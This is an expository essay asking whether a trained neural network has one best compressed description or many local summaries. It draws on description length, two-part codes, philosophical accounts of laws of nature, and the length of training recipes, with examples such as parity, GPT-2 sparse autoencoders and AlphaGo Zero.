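# Whether a trained neural network has one best compressed description or many local summaries

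## What it means to describe a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear step, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results are the layer's activations. Layer l computes a_l = σ(W_l a_(l−1) + b_l), where W_l holds the weights, b_l holds added constants (counted among the weights from here on) and σ is the non-linear step. Activations depend on the input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. To train a network, a program starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose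 the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but they don't choose the procedure that the trained network carries out, and they usually don't know what it is.

Interpretability research tries to work out that procedure. Researchers have the unusual advantage of being able to read every weight and run the network on any input. But *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network, though perfectly accurate, is needlessly long, and that each neuron plays several unrelated roles. The small language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has 67 million weights, and a full account at that level has to mention all of them. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that such an account is still an explanation, however complex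 it is. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, and how well it is understood depends on the reader.

Researchers look for descriptions of a trained network that are shorter than its weights. Whether a network has one short description that covers all its behaviour, or only many short summaries that each cover a part, depends first on what they want to describe and how they measure length.

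### Weights, function and trace

A researcher could try to compress a trained network's weights, its input-output function, or its trace. The input-output function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the network computes them. The trace is the set of activations in every layer over a range of inputs. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats the trace geometrically: it joins all the hidden activations for one input into a single vector and studies the set of such vectors that a network can produce. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from the weights alone to reading a program rather than watching it run.

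The weights determine the trace, and the trace determines the function because it ends in the outputs. So a short description of the weights, together with standard software for running networks and a list of the inputs, gives a short description of the trace and the function. Simple cases show that a short description of the trace or the function does not always yield a short description of the weights.

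*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with seven input bits and ten layers of 40 neurons each. There are only 128 possible inputs, so a 128-bit table can specify any yes-or-no function on them. Each network has more than 13,000 weights, which take up some 400,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. A vast number of weight settings produce the same table, and most of those settings have no description much shorter than a plain list of the weights.

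The trace can require a long description even when the function is simple. For example, a network can have random weights in its hidden layers and zeros for all the weights in its last layer. Its output is zero on every input, which is easy to describe, but its hidden activations have no simpler description than the random weights. The weights can also require a longer description than the trace. If a neuron outputs zero on every input, the weights leading out of it can take any values without changing the trace, because they only ever multiply zero.

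These gaps bear on faithfulness, which is how closely a description matches the network. A description can match only the network's outputs, or its internal steps as well. Braun and colleagues note that matching the weights is a stricter test, because different weights may give the same behaviour. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, one family of methods looks for short descriptions of the activations on each input, while their own method looks for short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, the chain of operations that turns an input into an output, and they call the description length of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for this. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. Saying that a network "compresses well" therefore means little without specifying whether the activations,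 the weights or the computation is being compressed.

### Measuring length in bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to describe it in a given language. In a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function is its Kolmogorov complexity. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this to a network's input-output function f, defining K(f) as the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x.

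The choice of language changes the length of an object's shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This is because a program in language A becomes a program in language B when you put an A-interpreter, written in B, in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed length. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald warns that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. He also warns that for a small object the constant may be larger than everything else, so which description counts as simplest depends on details of syntax.

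The usual remedy is to choose beforehand a weaker language in which one can compute the shortest description. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) defines such a language for networks, with symbols for inputs, neurons and connections and a shorthand for repetition. When a network is built to carry out a short program, the program's length and number of variables limit the length of the network's description in that language.

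For example, a yes-or-no function of ten bits has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs, so a table of its answers, with the inputs in a fixed order, is a string of 1,024 bits. The parity function can be described in one line instead, because it answers yes exactly when the number of ones is odd. The same line describes parity for 20 bits, where the table has more than a million entries.

If each of the table's 1,024 entries is instead set by a coin toss, almost certainly no such line exists, and a counting argument proves it. To save more than 10 bits, a description must have at most 1,013 bits. There are fewer than 2^1,014 strings that short, but 2^1,024 possible tables. Since each description can stand for only one table, fewer than one table in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. This holds for any language chosen before the coin tosses. The language has to be chosen first because, as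 Grünwald remarks, one could always invent a code afterwards in which this table is written "1".

Parity also shows how a limited description language can hide a pattern. Suppose a description can only list cases of the form "bit one is on, bit two is off, and so on", and the answer is yes if any case fits. Parity then needs 512 cases, each specifying all ten bits, which makes the description longer than the table. Someone who knew only that language would conclude that parity has no short description.

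Networks tend not to compute random tables, even though nearly all possible tables are random. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random weight settings for their seven-bit networks and recorded the function each one produced. In networks with a common kind of non-linear step, the probability of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. They estimated complexity with a standard compression algorithm because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. This bias toward simple functions weakened in some networks when the random weights came from a wider range. The results give a reason to expect simple functions, at least in small networks of this sort, but no reason to expect short descriptions of the weights or the trace.

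### Rules with exceptions, and tolerable error

Real networks are unlikely to be as clean as parity. If a network computed parity on all but five of the 1,024 inputs, a good description would give the parity rule and then list the five exceptions. Naming each exception takes ten bits, so the list adds about 50 bits. This description is a two-part code, which gives a general rule and then the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. Grünwald writes its length as L(H) + L(D|H), the bits needed to describe the hypothesis H plus the bits needed to describe the data D given H. One of his examples is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. The code for this table gives the coefficients of a quadratic formula, then the small deviations of the measured times from the formula.

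Minimising the total length is not enough to find a meaningful rule. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a "rule" which fits only this one data set always achieves the minimum, because it puts everything into the first part of the description. A more useful description has nearly the same total length but a simple first part. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* discusses one of Kolmogorov's structure functions, which helps find such a description by giving the shortest total possible for each limit on the rule's length. For parity with five exceptions, the total stays near 1,024 bits until the limit is high enough to allow the parity rule, then drops sharply. A network governed by one global rule would show a similar drop, while the total for a network made of many unrelated rules would fall in many small steps, one each time the limit allowed another rule.

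Many users of a description would accept one that leaves out the exceptions. Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory concerned with how few bits suffice when the receiver tolerates a given amount of error. Rao applies this idea to explanations using two functions: the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve, and the fewest bits that keep the error below a threshold δ. Both functions describe the same curve, which depends on how error is measured. Without its five exceptions, the parity rule is wrong on only about 0.5 per cent of inputs, so its average error is low, but its worst-case error is as large as possible. A typical coin-toss table has no comparably short approximation, since even a description that may get a tenth of the entries wrong needs around 540 bits. Theorems are needed to establish how far such curves can fall for networks in general.

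Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure the trade-off for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A layer of GPT-2 has 768 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), which take 5,376 bits to send at 7 bits each. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, reduces this to 1,405 bits. About 65 of the 25,000 features are active on a token, and each takes 7 bits for its strength and a little under 15 for its place in the dictionary. Some accuracy is lost, as the rewritten activations account for 93 per cent of the variance in the originals. The 1,405 bits exclude the dictionary, which has 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each. At 8 bits a number, sending the dictionary takes about 154 million bits, so the method uses fewer bits overall only after some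 39,000 tokens.

### One description or many

A global description is meant to hold for all the inputs a network handles, while a local summary is meant to hold for one input, one behaviour or one domain of inputs. Erasmus and colleagues treat the distinction as relative, so an explanation is local compared with another if what it explains is a subset of what the other explains. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. "Return the input unchanged" is a complete summary for positive inputs, but negative inputs need "flip the sign".

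Those two summaries form a global description when combined with a selector, the rule that determines which local summary applies to a given input. Here the selector just checks the sign. In general, a selector adds bits to the description, which can cancel the savings from using local summaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is active at a time. They report a description length of 13,993 bits per token, but their own formula, which adds the bits for strength to the bits for the index, gives about 2,006. Both figures exceed the ordinary sparse autoencoder's 1,405, and nearly all of the bits are used to identify the active entry.

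Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar problem with weights. One could invent a separate set of weights for each training input that reproduces the network's output on that input alone. Each local account would be short and correct, but together they would form a giant lookup table with no connection to what the network does inside. The researchers therefore require that local accounts can be combined. If some parts of the network are enough for one input and other parts are enough for a second, all those parts together should still give roughly the right output on both.

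The choice between one description and many turns out to contain three questions, and a person can answer them differently.

1. Does a short global description exist? Some global description always does, since the weights are one. The issue is how much shorter another could be, for which object and at what error.
2. Is it unique? Even the formal theory allows for ties, which *Meaningful Information* breaks by taking whichever shortest program comes first in a standard list. Braun and colleagues are careful to write "if" when they speak of a network's unique set of mechanisms, and rival explanations of one small network can be hard to tell apart.
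3. Would it help anyone understand the network? A training recipe (the code, data and random seed that produced the weights) may be far shorter than the weights and still leave a reader with no idea what the network learned.

Those who expect one description argue that a network handles far more inputs than it could store answers for, so it must reuse machinery, which only has to be described once. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to merge explanations of single inputs into accounts of narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and to keep merging until they cover the whole model. They are not sure their current method is robust enough for this.

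Those who expect many local summaries reason that a network trained on varied material learns much of that variety, so any description that holds everywhere must include many details. A local summary can be short because it omits most of them, and Rao argues that it can still be accurate in its own region. The summaries and the selector that chooses among them may together take as many bits as a global description, but a reader with one problem needs only the summary that covers it.

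## Laws of nature as a model for explaining networks, and where the comparison fails

The hope for one short description of a network owes much to physics, where a few equations cover a wide range of events. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use the history of astronomy as their main example. Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions for two decades but could not predict them. Johannes Kepler found three laws in Brahe's records: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and those farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. With these laws, a few numbers for each planet, such as the size and eccentricity of its ellipse, replace a thick book of coordinates. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation then explained Kepler's laws.

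In a two-part code, either Kepler's laws or Newton's could serve as the general rule, and the data determine which gives the shorter total. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Kepler's laws compress planetary positions well but don't help with moons, comets, tides or falling objects. Newton's laws cover all of these, so they give the shorter total once the data include them. If networks were like the solar system, researchers who extended an explanation from one behaviour to many would eventually arrive at a similarly general description of the network.

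### Laws as the best system

David Lewis, building on John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, defined laws of nature in terms of the best description of the world. The candidates are true deductive systems, each consisting of axioms and everything that follows from them. A system is stronger if it rules out more ways the world might have been, and simpler if it has fewer or less complex axioms. Adding an axiom usually makes a system stronger but less simple. In *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, Callender and Cohen (2010) write that, on this account, a true generalisation is a law if and only if it is an axiom of every system that best balances strength and simplicity.

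Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, plausibly counts as a law because a system of axioms describing the world without it would either omit a great many truths or need a huge list of axioms about where particles are at each moment. "All your children have brown hair" is not a law even if it is true, because a system can briefly list the children and their hair colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two similar truths, that no uranium sphere is a mile across and that no gold sphere is. The nature of uranium guarantees the first. An axiom stating the second would add almost no strength and make the system less simple, so it is probably not a law.

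Lewis's balance resembles a two-part code. Simpler axioms correspond to a smaller L(H), and a stronger system leaves fewer facts to list separately, which reduces L(D|H). Unlike Lewis's balance, the two-part code measures both terms in bits, so one can add them.

Lewis's method can select a best system even when there is little to discover. Meyer (2025), in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, objects that the method finds laws in worlds that have none, and concludes that it is at best an incomplete account of what a law is. A network will also have some description with the best balance even if it is a jumble of unrelated rules, just as a table of coin tosses has a shortest program. To show that a network is like the solar system, one would also have to show that its best description is far shorter than its weights.

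Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must simply accept. In Philip Kitcher's 1981 version, scientists look for a small set of argument patterns that they can reuse to derive many different conclusions. An explanation of a network would unify facts in this sense if it showed that several seemingly separate behaviours involve the same mechanism.

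Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, find that methods for explaining networks often neglect unification. They also define a related quantity, co-explanation, which compares the probability that an explanation E gives to all the observations together with the probabilities it gives to each one alone:

CoEx(E) = log P(x_1, …, x_n | E) − Σ log P(x_i | E)

For the 1,024-entry parity table, suppose E states that the table is either parity or its reverse, with equal probability. Each entry alone has probability 1/2, and so does the correct table as a whole, which makes the co-explanation 1,023 bits. An explanation that treats the entries as separate coin tosses scores zero. Unfortunately, so does the explanation that the table is parity, because it makes every entry certain on its own. A complete account of a network's outputs would score zero for the same reason, whether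 it was a single rule or a lookup table, although description length does distinguish the two.

A highly unified description can also be hard to use. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Logicians normally use several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective, "not both", can replace them all, and in 1917 Jean Nicod reduced the axioms of propositional logic to one. But with ↑ for "not both", "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network has the same weakness. It uses only a few kinds of operation, but describing anything the network does takes millions of operations.

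### Several good descriptions of one world

How simple a system is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" for the reverse. In a language where these are the basic colour words, "all emeralds are green" is a complicated statement. Lewis noticed a more extreme problem. For any system, however elaborate, one can invent a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where the whole system is true. "Everything is F" is then extremely simple and rules out at least as much as the original system. In the same way, one can invent a code in which a particular random table is written "1".

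Lewis's solution was to allow only predicates that refer to "perfectly natural" properties. Callender and Cohen reply that nobody could tell which properties these are, even after seeing the whole of history with unlimited computing power. Their alternative, first set out in *A better best system account of lawhood*, is to fix a vocabulary and speak of laws relative to it. The laws might include Schrödinger's equation if the basic terms are mass, charge and spin, or Malthus's law if they are the terms of ecology. Malthus's law, P(t) = P_0·e^(rt), describes a population that starts at size P_0 and grows at rate r. Each science gets its own best system, even though particles still determine everything that organisms do.

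In *Better Best Systems*, Backmann and Reutlinger judge this proposal too good to be true. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018) argue in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood* that one can answer Lewis's problem without either natural properties or relative laws.

For networks, the problem is milder if any program counts as a description, because the constant difference between programming languages may matter little when descriptions run to millions of bits. But researchers don't search all programs. They look for descriptions in terms of neurons, features or parameter components, and a regularity with a short description in one of these vocabularies may need a long one in another, just as parity does for someone who can only list cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that which explanation is simplest can also depend on how simplicity is measured. The explanation with the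 fewest entities, the one that takes the fewest bits to state, and the one generated by the shortest program may all be different.

Nancy Cartwright argues in *The Dappled World* (1999) that the disunity is in the world itself. She holds that laws arise only under very special arrangements, so some features of the world are precisely ordered, some are roughly regular, and others behave in their own ways. In the book's opening lines, quoted in *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright* (2014), she describes the laws as "a patchwork, not a pyramid". She explains in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* that she opposes fundamentalism, not realism. Fundamentalists believe in laws that all physical phenomena obey, a position Hoefer defends against her in *For Fundamentalism*.

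Callender and Cohen's main objection is that Cartwright largely gives up the principle that small-scale facts determine large-scale ones. Even if the principle fails in nature, it holds for a network, because the weights and the input determine every activation and output. A network can therefore be a patchwork only in the weaker sense that the rules describing it on different kinds of input have little in common apart from the underlying arithmetic.

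An illustration of Cartwright's, retold by Callender and Cohen, suggests how such a patchwork might arise. In one version, God chooses the laws of physics and the starting conditions, and Saint Peter has to work out which large-scale regularities follow. In the other, God writes down every regularity the world should have, at every scale, and Saint Peter has to find starting conditions that produce them all. Callender and Cohen object that the second version requires suspiciously convenient starting conditions. But neural networks are trained in much this way. Engineers specify the outputs they want on a set of examples, and the training program searches for weights that produce them. A separate regularity for each kind of example would therefore be no coincidence, though it would not be inevitable, since the same weights have to work for every example.

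Daniel Dennett gave a more modest reason for expecting several descriptions. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a plain listing. The same data can contain more than one such pattern. Suppose a picture has 900 black or white dots, so that a plain listing takes 900 bits. One observer has a 50-bit rule that gets a quarter of the dots wrong, and an efficient code for the corrections takes about 730 bits. Another has a 358-bit rule that gets only a tenth wrong and needs about 422 bits of corrections. Both descriptions total about 780 bits, which is shorter than the listing, so both patterns are real, and total length gives no reason to prefer either. An observer who wants a quick, rough account will choose the 50-bit rule, while one who needs accuracy will choose the 358-bit rule.

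### Kepler and the stenographer

Two compressions of the same records can also differ in what they explain. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue as a much shorter book by abbreviating the terms that recur. Kepler shortened the same records, but his laws also predict where Venus will be on future dates. The stenographer has found regularities in Brahe's notation, which might help shorten other books in that notation but don't help predict the sky. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that when someone compresses data, we still have to ask which structure they have captured.

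It is easy to compress a network without learning what it computes. For example, a file of weights may shrink just because the numbers have more digits than they need. Kepler's success suggests a test. A description that captures the computation should predict things that were not in the original records, such as the outputs on new inputs or the effect of an ablation, in which a researcher removes or zeroes part of the network. A shorthand for recorded activations would not help predict either.

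Queloz and Beckmann express the aim as minimising L(D_future | M) + λL(M), where M is the model, D_future is data not yet seen, and λ is the weight given to simplicity. They suggest that a theoretical physicist may have reason to set λ high and an ethnographer to set it low. On one of their readings, λ measures how strongly a person presumes that a simple, unified model exists. A researcher who sets λ high for networks because Newton succeeded in physics will prefer simple accounts of a network before looking at it, and cannot then treat that preference as evidence that the network is simple.

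Queloz and Beckmann also attribute the brevity of human theories partly to social life. People need to show others that they understand something and to teach it, and a few principles short enough for conversation make both easier. A system optimised only for accuracy doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to predict well by means too complicated to communicate. This helps explain why people look for short theories like Kepler's, but not why planetary motion turned out to have one. It also leaves open whether a search for a short theory of a neural network would succeed.

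### Gases, starting conditions and balloons

A gas may seem a better comparison than the solar system because, like a network, it has a vast number of interacting parts. Nobody could communicate the state of every atom, yet temperature, pressure and a few other variables are enough to predict and control the gas. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that brains have a similar middle-level description for complicated abilities, although this is a common hope. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording see trained networks as like brains in this respect, since both store information from the world in a distributed pattern of connections.

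The neurons of an artificial network are exchangeable only in a trivial sense. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, but swapping only their incoming weights generally changes it. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the freedom to reorder neurons can shorten a description by at most log2(1000!), or about 8,500 bits. If each neuron has 1,000 incoming weights of 32 bits, the layer's incoming weights take up 32 million bits, so the saving is less than 0.03 per cent. The weights also differ from the atoms of a gas because collisions soon scramble an atom's motion, whereas training is meant to have lasting effects on the weights.

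The gas comparison works for some idealised networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review theories in which the layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, a theorist can describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, similarly comes from a limit of infinitely many particles and still describes real gases well.

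What the infinite network learns depends on how the theorist scales its starting weights. Under one scaling, the weights barely move during training, which makes the mathematics easy, but the network develops no new features, unlike most practical networks. Under another scaling, the network does develop features, and groups of neurons specialise in different aspects of the data. A description of the population has to include those specialisations, so it will be short only if the structure the network has learned from the data is simple.

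Another difference is that physicists had to discover the equations governing planets and gases, whereas engineers choose the basic equations of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a reversal of the natural sciences, because interpretability researchers begin with the complete mathematics and use experiments to understand it, while natural scientists look for mathematics that fits their observations.

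The rule that computes each layer from the one before is short and exact. It also holds for every network of the same design, including one with random weights, so it can't explain why one network recognises dogs and another recognises handwriting. Those differences lie in the weights, which play a role similar to starting conditions in physics. In this sense researchers already have their equivalent of Newton's laws, but they want something closer to thermodynamics or ecology, which use their own concepts to describe what the lower level already determines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that turning low-level explanations into higher-level ones may be difficult or even impossible.

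Applying the laws of nature to the solar system requires only a short list of numbers for the starting conditions, whereas the equivalent information for a network may be nearly the whole description. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No one could derive these facts from a law of nature. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and if each involved only 1,000 bits of arbitrary knowledge, that knowledge alone would take up 30 million bits. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that systems with broad, human-like abilities should be hard or impossible to compress into a small size.

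Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that data sampled from the world inherit its regularities, so the training data are not all arbitrary. An equation and starting conditions are enough to describe an idealised pendulum, however many observations there are. More importantly, the balloon argument limits how short a complete description can be, but it does not show that the description must split into unrelated parts. A telephone directory is full of arbitrary facts, yet one sentence explains how to look up a number. A network might likewise store a million facts by one uniform method. Its global description would state the method once and then list the facts. A local summary about balloons would be shorter only because it left out everything else.

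Games are a harder test because the rules for playing well may themselves be complex. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording give a three-rule policy that never loses. They know of no compact way to evaluate a Go position. They think good play in Go requires a very large number of rules, and that any small selection of them would leave out much useful information. This judgement is based on long human experience with the game, not on a proof. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and say a useful one would let people write a strong Go program or image recogniser directly, with no training.

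### Choosing a level of precision

If good play at Go does need a long tail of rules, then its best description depends on how well one wants to play. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's more general remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Prompted by the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose, they add that one must also choose a metric to define precision. For instance, the parity rule without its five exceptions has a low average error but a high worst-case error.

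Descriptions in physics also have limited precision. Kepler's laws locate a planet to within a small fraction of a degree, and anyone who needs more precision must account for the planets' pull on one another. But the same ellipses usually suit an observer who wants a planet's position to the nearest degree and one who wants it to the nearest half degree, so the two can agree on the description without first agreeing on the precision.

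We can tell when to expect such agreement by tracking the length of the shortest total description as the limit on the rule's length rises, as with the parity table and its exceptions. For tic-tac-toe, the total falls sharply once the limit is high enough to allow the three rules, and longer rules don't reduce it further. If Go is as Lillicrap and Kording describe it, the total keeps falling gradually as the limit rises, and requiring more accuracy changes the best description somewhat each time. Vaintrob's remark applies to both games, but it only prevents people from settling on one description in the case of Go. We would have to measure a given network to know which game it resembles.

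### Laws for training and for populations of networks

These differences all concern explanations of a single network. But physicists do not look for a separate law for every stone, so one could argue that the proper counterpart to physics would be a set of laws for how networks in general learn. Such laws could be short even if no individual network had a short description. For instance, the set of all 1,024-bit strings takes one line to define, although nearly every string in it takes about 1,024 bits to describe.

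Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of this kind is emerging, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". They want it to predict important properties of training, hidden activations, final weights and performance from first principles. It would mainly describe coarse statistics and deliberately leave out detail, because a theory that included every detail would be as complex as the thing it describes. They are encouraged by similarities between networks. For example, image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They reason that behaviour shared by many networks should have a simpler description than any one of those networks. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far the similarity extends, and that apparent convergence between networks' internal representations depends on how researchers measure it.

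One of their quantitative regularities concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far the training program moves the weights at each step. The error can be pictured as a landscape over all possible weights, where the program moves downhill by η times the slope. The sharpness is the landscape's curvature in the direction where it curves most steeply (the largest eigenvalue of the error's matrix of second derivatives). When the program uses the whole training set for every step, the sharpness typically rises for a while and then stays close to 2/η. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a 2021 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who found the pattern in three network designs trained to classify small images at various learning rates.

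The value 2/η comes from a short calculation. Suppose the landscape is a valley with curvature c and the weight is at distance x from the bottom. The slope there is cx, so one step takes the weight to x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x. The distance shrinks only if ηc is less than 2. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit on the curvature is 100. At a curvature of 110, each step multiplies the distance by −1.2, so the weight swings across the valley, farther each time. In a real network the valley is not a perfect parabola, and the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness. Theorists can now predict this correction quite accurately. They understand the earlier rise in sharpness less well, and their proofs that it happens cover only networks without non-linear steps.

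This regularity lets an engineer predict a property of the finished network from the learning rate while knowing very little about the data. For the same reason, the prediction provides very little information about what the network has learned. If one network learns to classify birds and another handwriting, both at a learning rate of 0.02, both can end up with a sharpness near 100. Sharpness is one number that depends on all the weights, and an engineer can't determine from it which features each network uses, which inputs it gets wrong, or whether one rule or thousands of special cases would describe it best.

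Scaling laws have a similar limitation. They describe how, within a family of networks, the average error on new examples falls as a power of network size, data and computation. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Even if one could, two networks with the same average error might fail on different inputs.

Some shared regularities describe more of a network's interior. Simon and colleagues report that in trained classifiers, the activations in the last hidden layer tend to cluster tightly around one average for each class, and these averages are equally far from one another. Consider a network with 10 classes, 50,000 training images and 512 activations in that layer. A full record of those activations contains 25.6 million numbers, but the ten averages take only 5,120, so the clustering makes an approximate record 5,000 times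 shorter. The equal spacing saves only 44 more numbers, by replacing the 45 distances between pairs of averages with one. These regularities hold for many networks, but they describe only where the images end up. They leave out how the earlier layers separate a cat from a dog, which most people would want an explanation to include.

Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They hope it will serve as the physics of networks, with mechanistic interpretability (the search for features and circuits inside trained networks) as the biology. General laws can still help explain individual networks. In their paper on evaluating explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a virtue when an explanation appeals to universal principles about networks. An explanation of one classifier could assume the clustering rule and use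 its bits to describe how that classifier tells the classes apart. How much this shortens the explanation depends on how much of the network the shared principles cover, and they would not cover what the classifier happened to learn about balloons.

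## Describing a network by how it was made

The recipe for a particular network, unlike the general laws of training, leaves out nothing that the network has learned, since anyone who runs the same code on the same data with the same seed should get the same weights. Lillicrap and Kording base their main argument on the difference between the recipe and the trained network. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and specialists understand every line. Training then produces millions of weights, which nobody can read. Because Lillicrap and Kording think people can only understand compact descriptions, they advise researchers to understand a network through its objective (the measure of error that training reduces), its architecture (the layers and their connections) and its learning rule (the procedure that adjusts the weights).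 They conjecture that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do better to study learning and development than the properties of individual cells.

This advice matters for games like Go, which, unlike tic-tac-toe, have no compact rules for good play. A short procedure can still produce a strong player. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes such a procedure for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The network starts with random weights and plays games using a search through possible moves, which makes the play slightly better than the network's own. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves played and the results of the games, and newer games replace older ones. The paper then investigates what the trained network had learned about chess, which no one knew from the procedure alone.

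In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) reply directly that understanding the code is not understanding the network, just as describing the brain in terms of physics is not understanding the brain. In a 2016 workshop talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni had already attacked a premise of the argument. Yarkoni called the common claim that we understand little about learned representations a "mysterian" view, and found it surprising and troubling.

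### How long the recipe is

The argument can be made exact with Kolmogorov complexity. If a training program T turns data D and a seed s into weights W, then

K(W) ≤ K(T) + K(D) + K(s) + c

A program that contains the shortest descriptions of T, D and s can unpack them, run the training and print W. The constant c covers the instructions for these steps, which are the same for every network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more general form of this inequality, in which the output of a deterministic procedure is at most as complex as the procedure and its input together, plus a constant.

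The seed is a number from which the program generates all its seemingly random choices. In the language models of *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), it determines both the starting weights and the order of the training data. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) points out that trained networks retain random information from both, so compressing their weights directly gives a poor estimate of their complexity. A 64-bit seed can replace all of this random information. If the starting weights had come from a physical source such as radioactive decay, there would be no seed, and the recipe would have to list those weights.

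The bound also assumes that a recipe always gives the same weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. The experiments in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) used fixed seeds, but repeated runs still differed in error by up to about 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes software that reproduces a run bit for bit, though different hardware should give only statistically similar results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. They trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and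 shared a record of the rounding decisions. This record becomes part of the recipe and makes it longer.

The gap between recipe and weights is largest for a network that learns by self-play. According to *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), the network of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had 20 blocks of 256 planes and later grew to 40 blocks. A plane is a grid of activations, one for each point on the board. Each activation depends on a small patch of every plane in the previous layer. *AlphaDDA* (2021) reports that the patches in AlphaZero are three by three. If AlphaGo Zero used the same size, a layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. With two layers per block, 20 blocks have about 23.6 million weights, or 755 million bits at 32 bits per weight.

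The recipe consists of the rules of Go, the code for the network, search and training, and a seed. Even if the code ran to 10,000 lines, at 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, it would take up only 3.2 million bits, less than 0.5% of the length of the weights. The recipe doesn't need to include any games, because the program regenerates them whenever someone runs it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At 200 moves a game and 9 bits a move, a record of them would take up about 8.8 billion bits, more than ten times as much as the weights.

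The training history of a real network can be more complicated. Volunteers' computers generate the self-play games for KataGo, an open Go program. In April 2026 the project also began using a network that outside contributors had trained, and their additional data. A recipe that reproduced KataGo's present weights exactly would have to include much of this history, such as which games were available at each stage of training.

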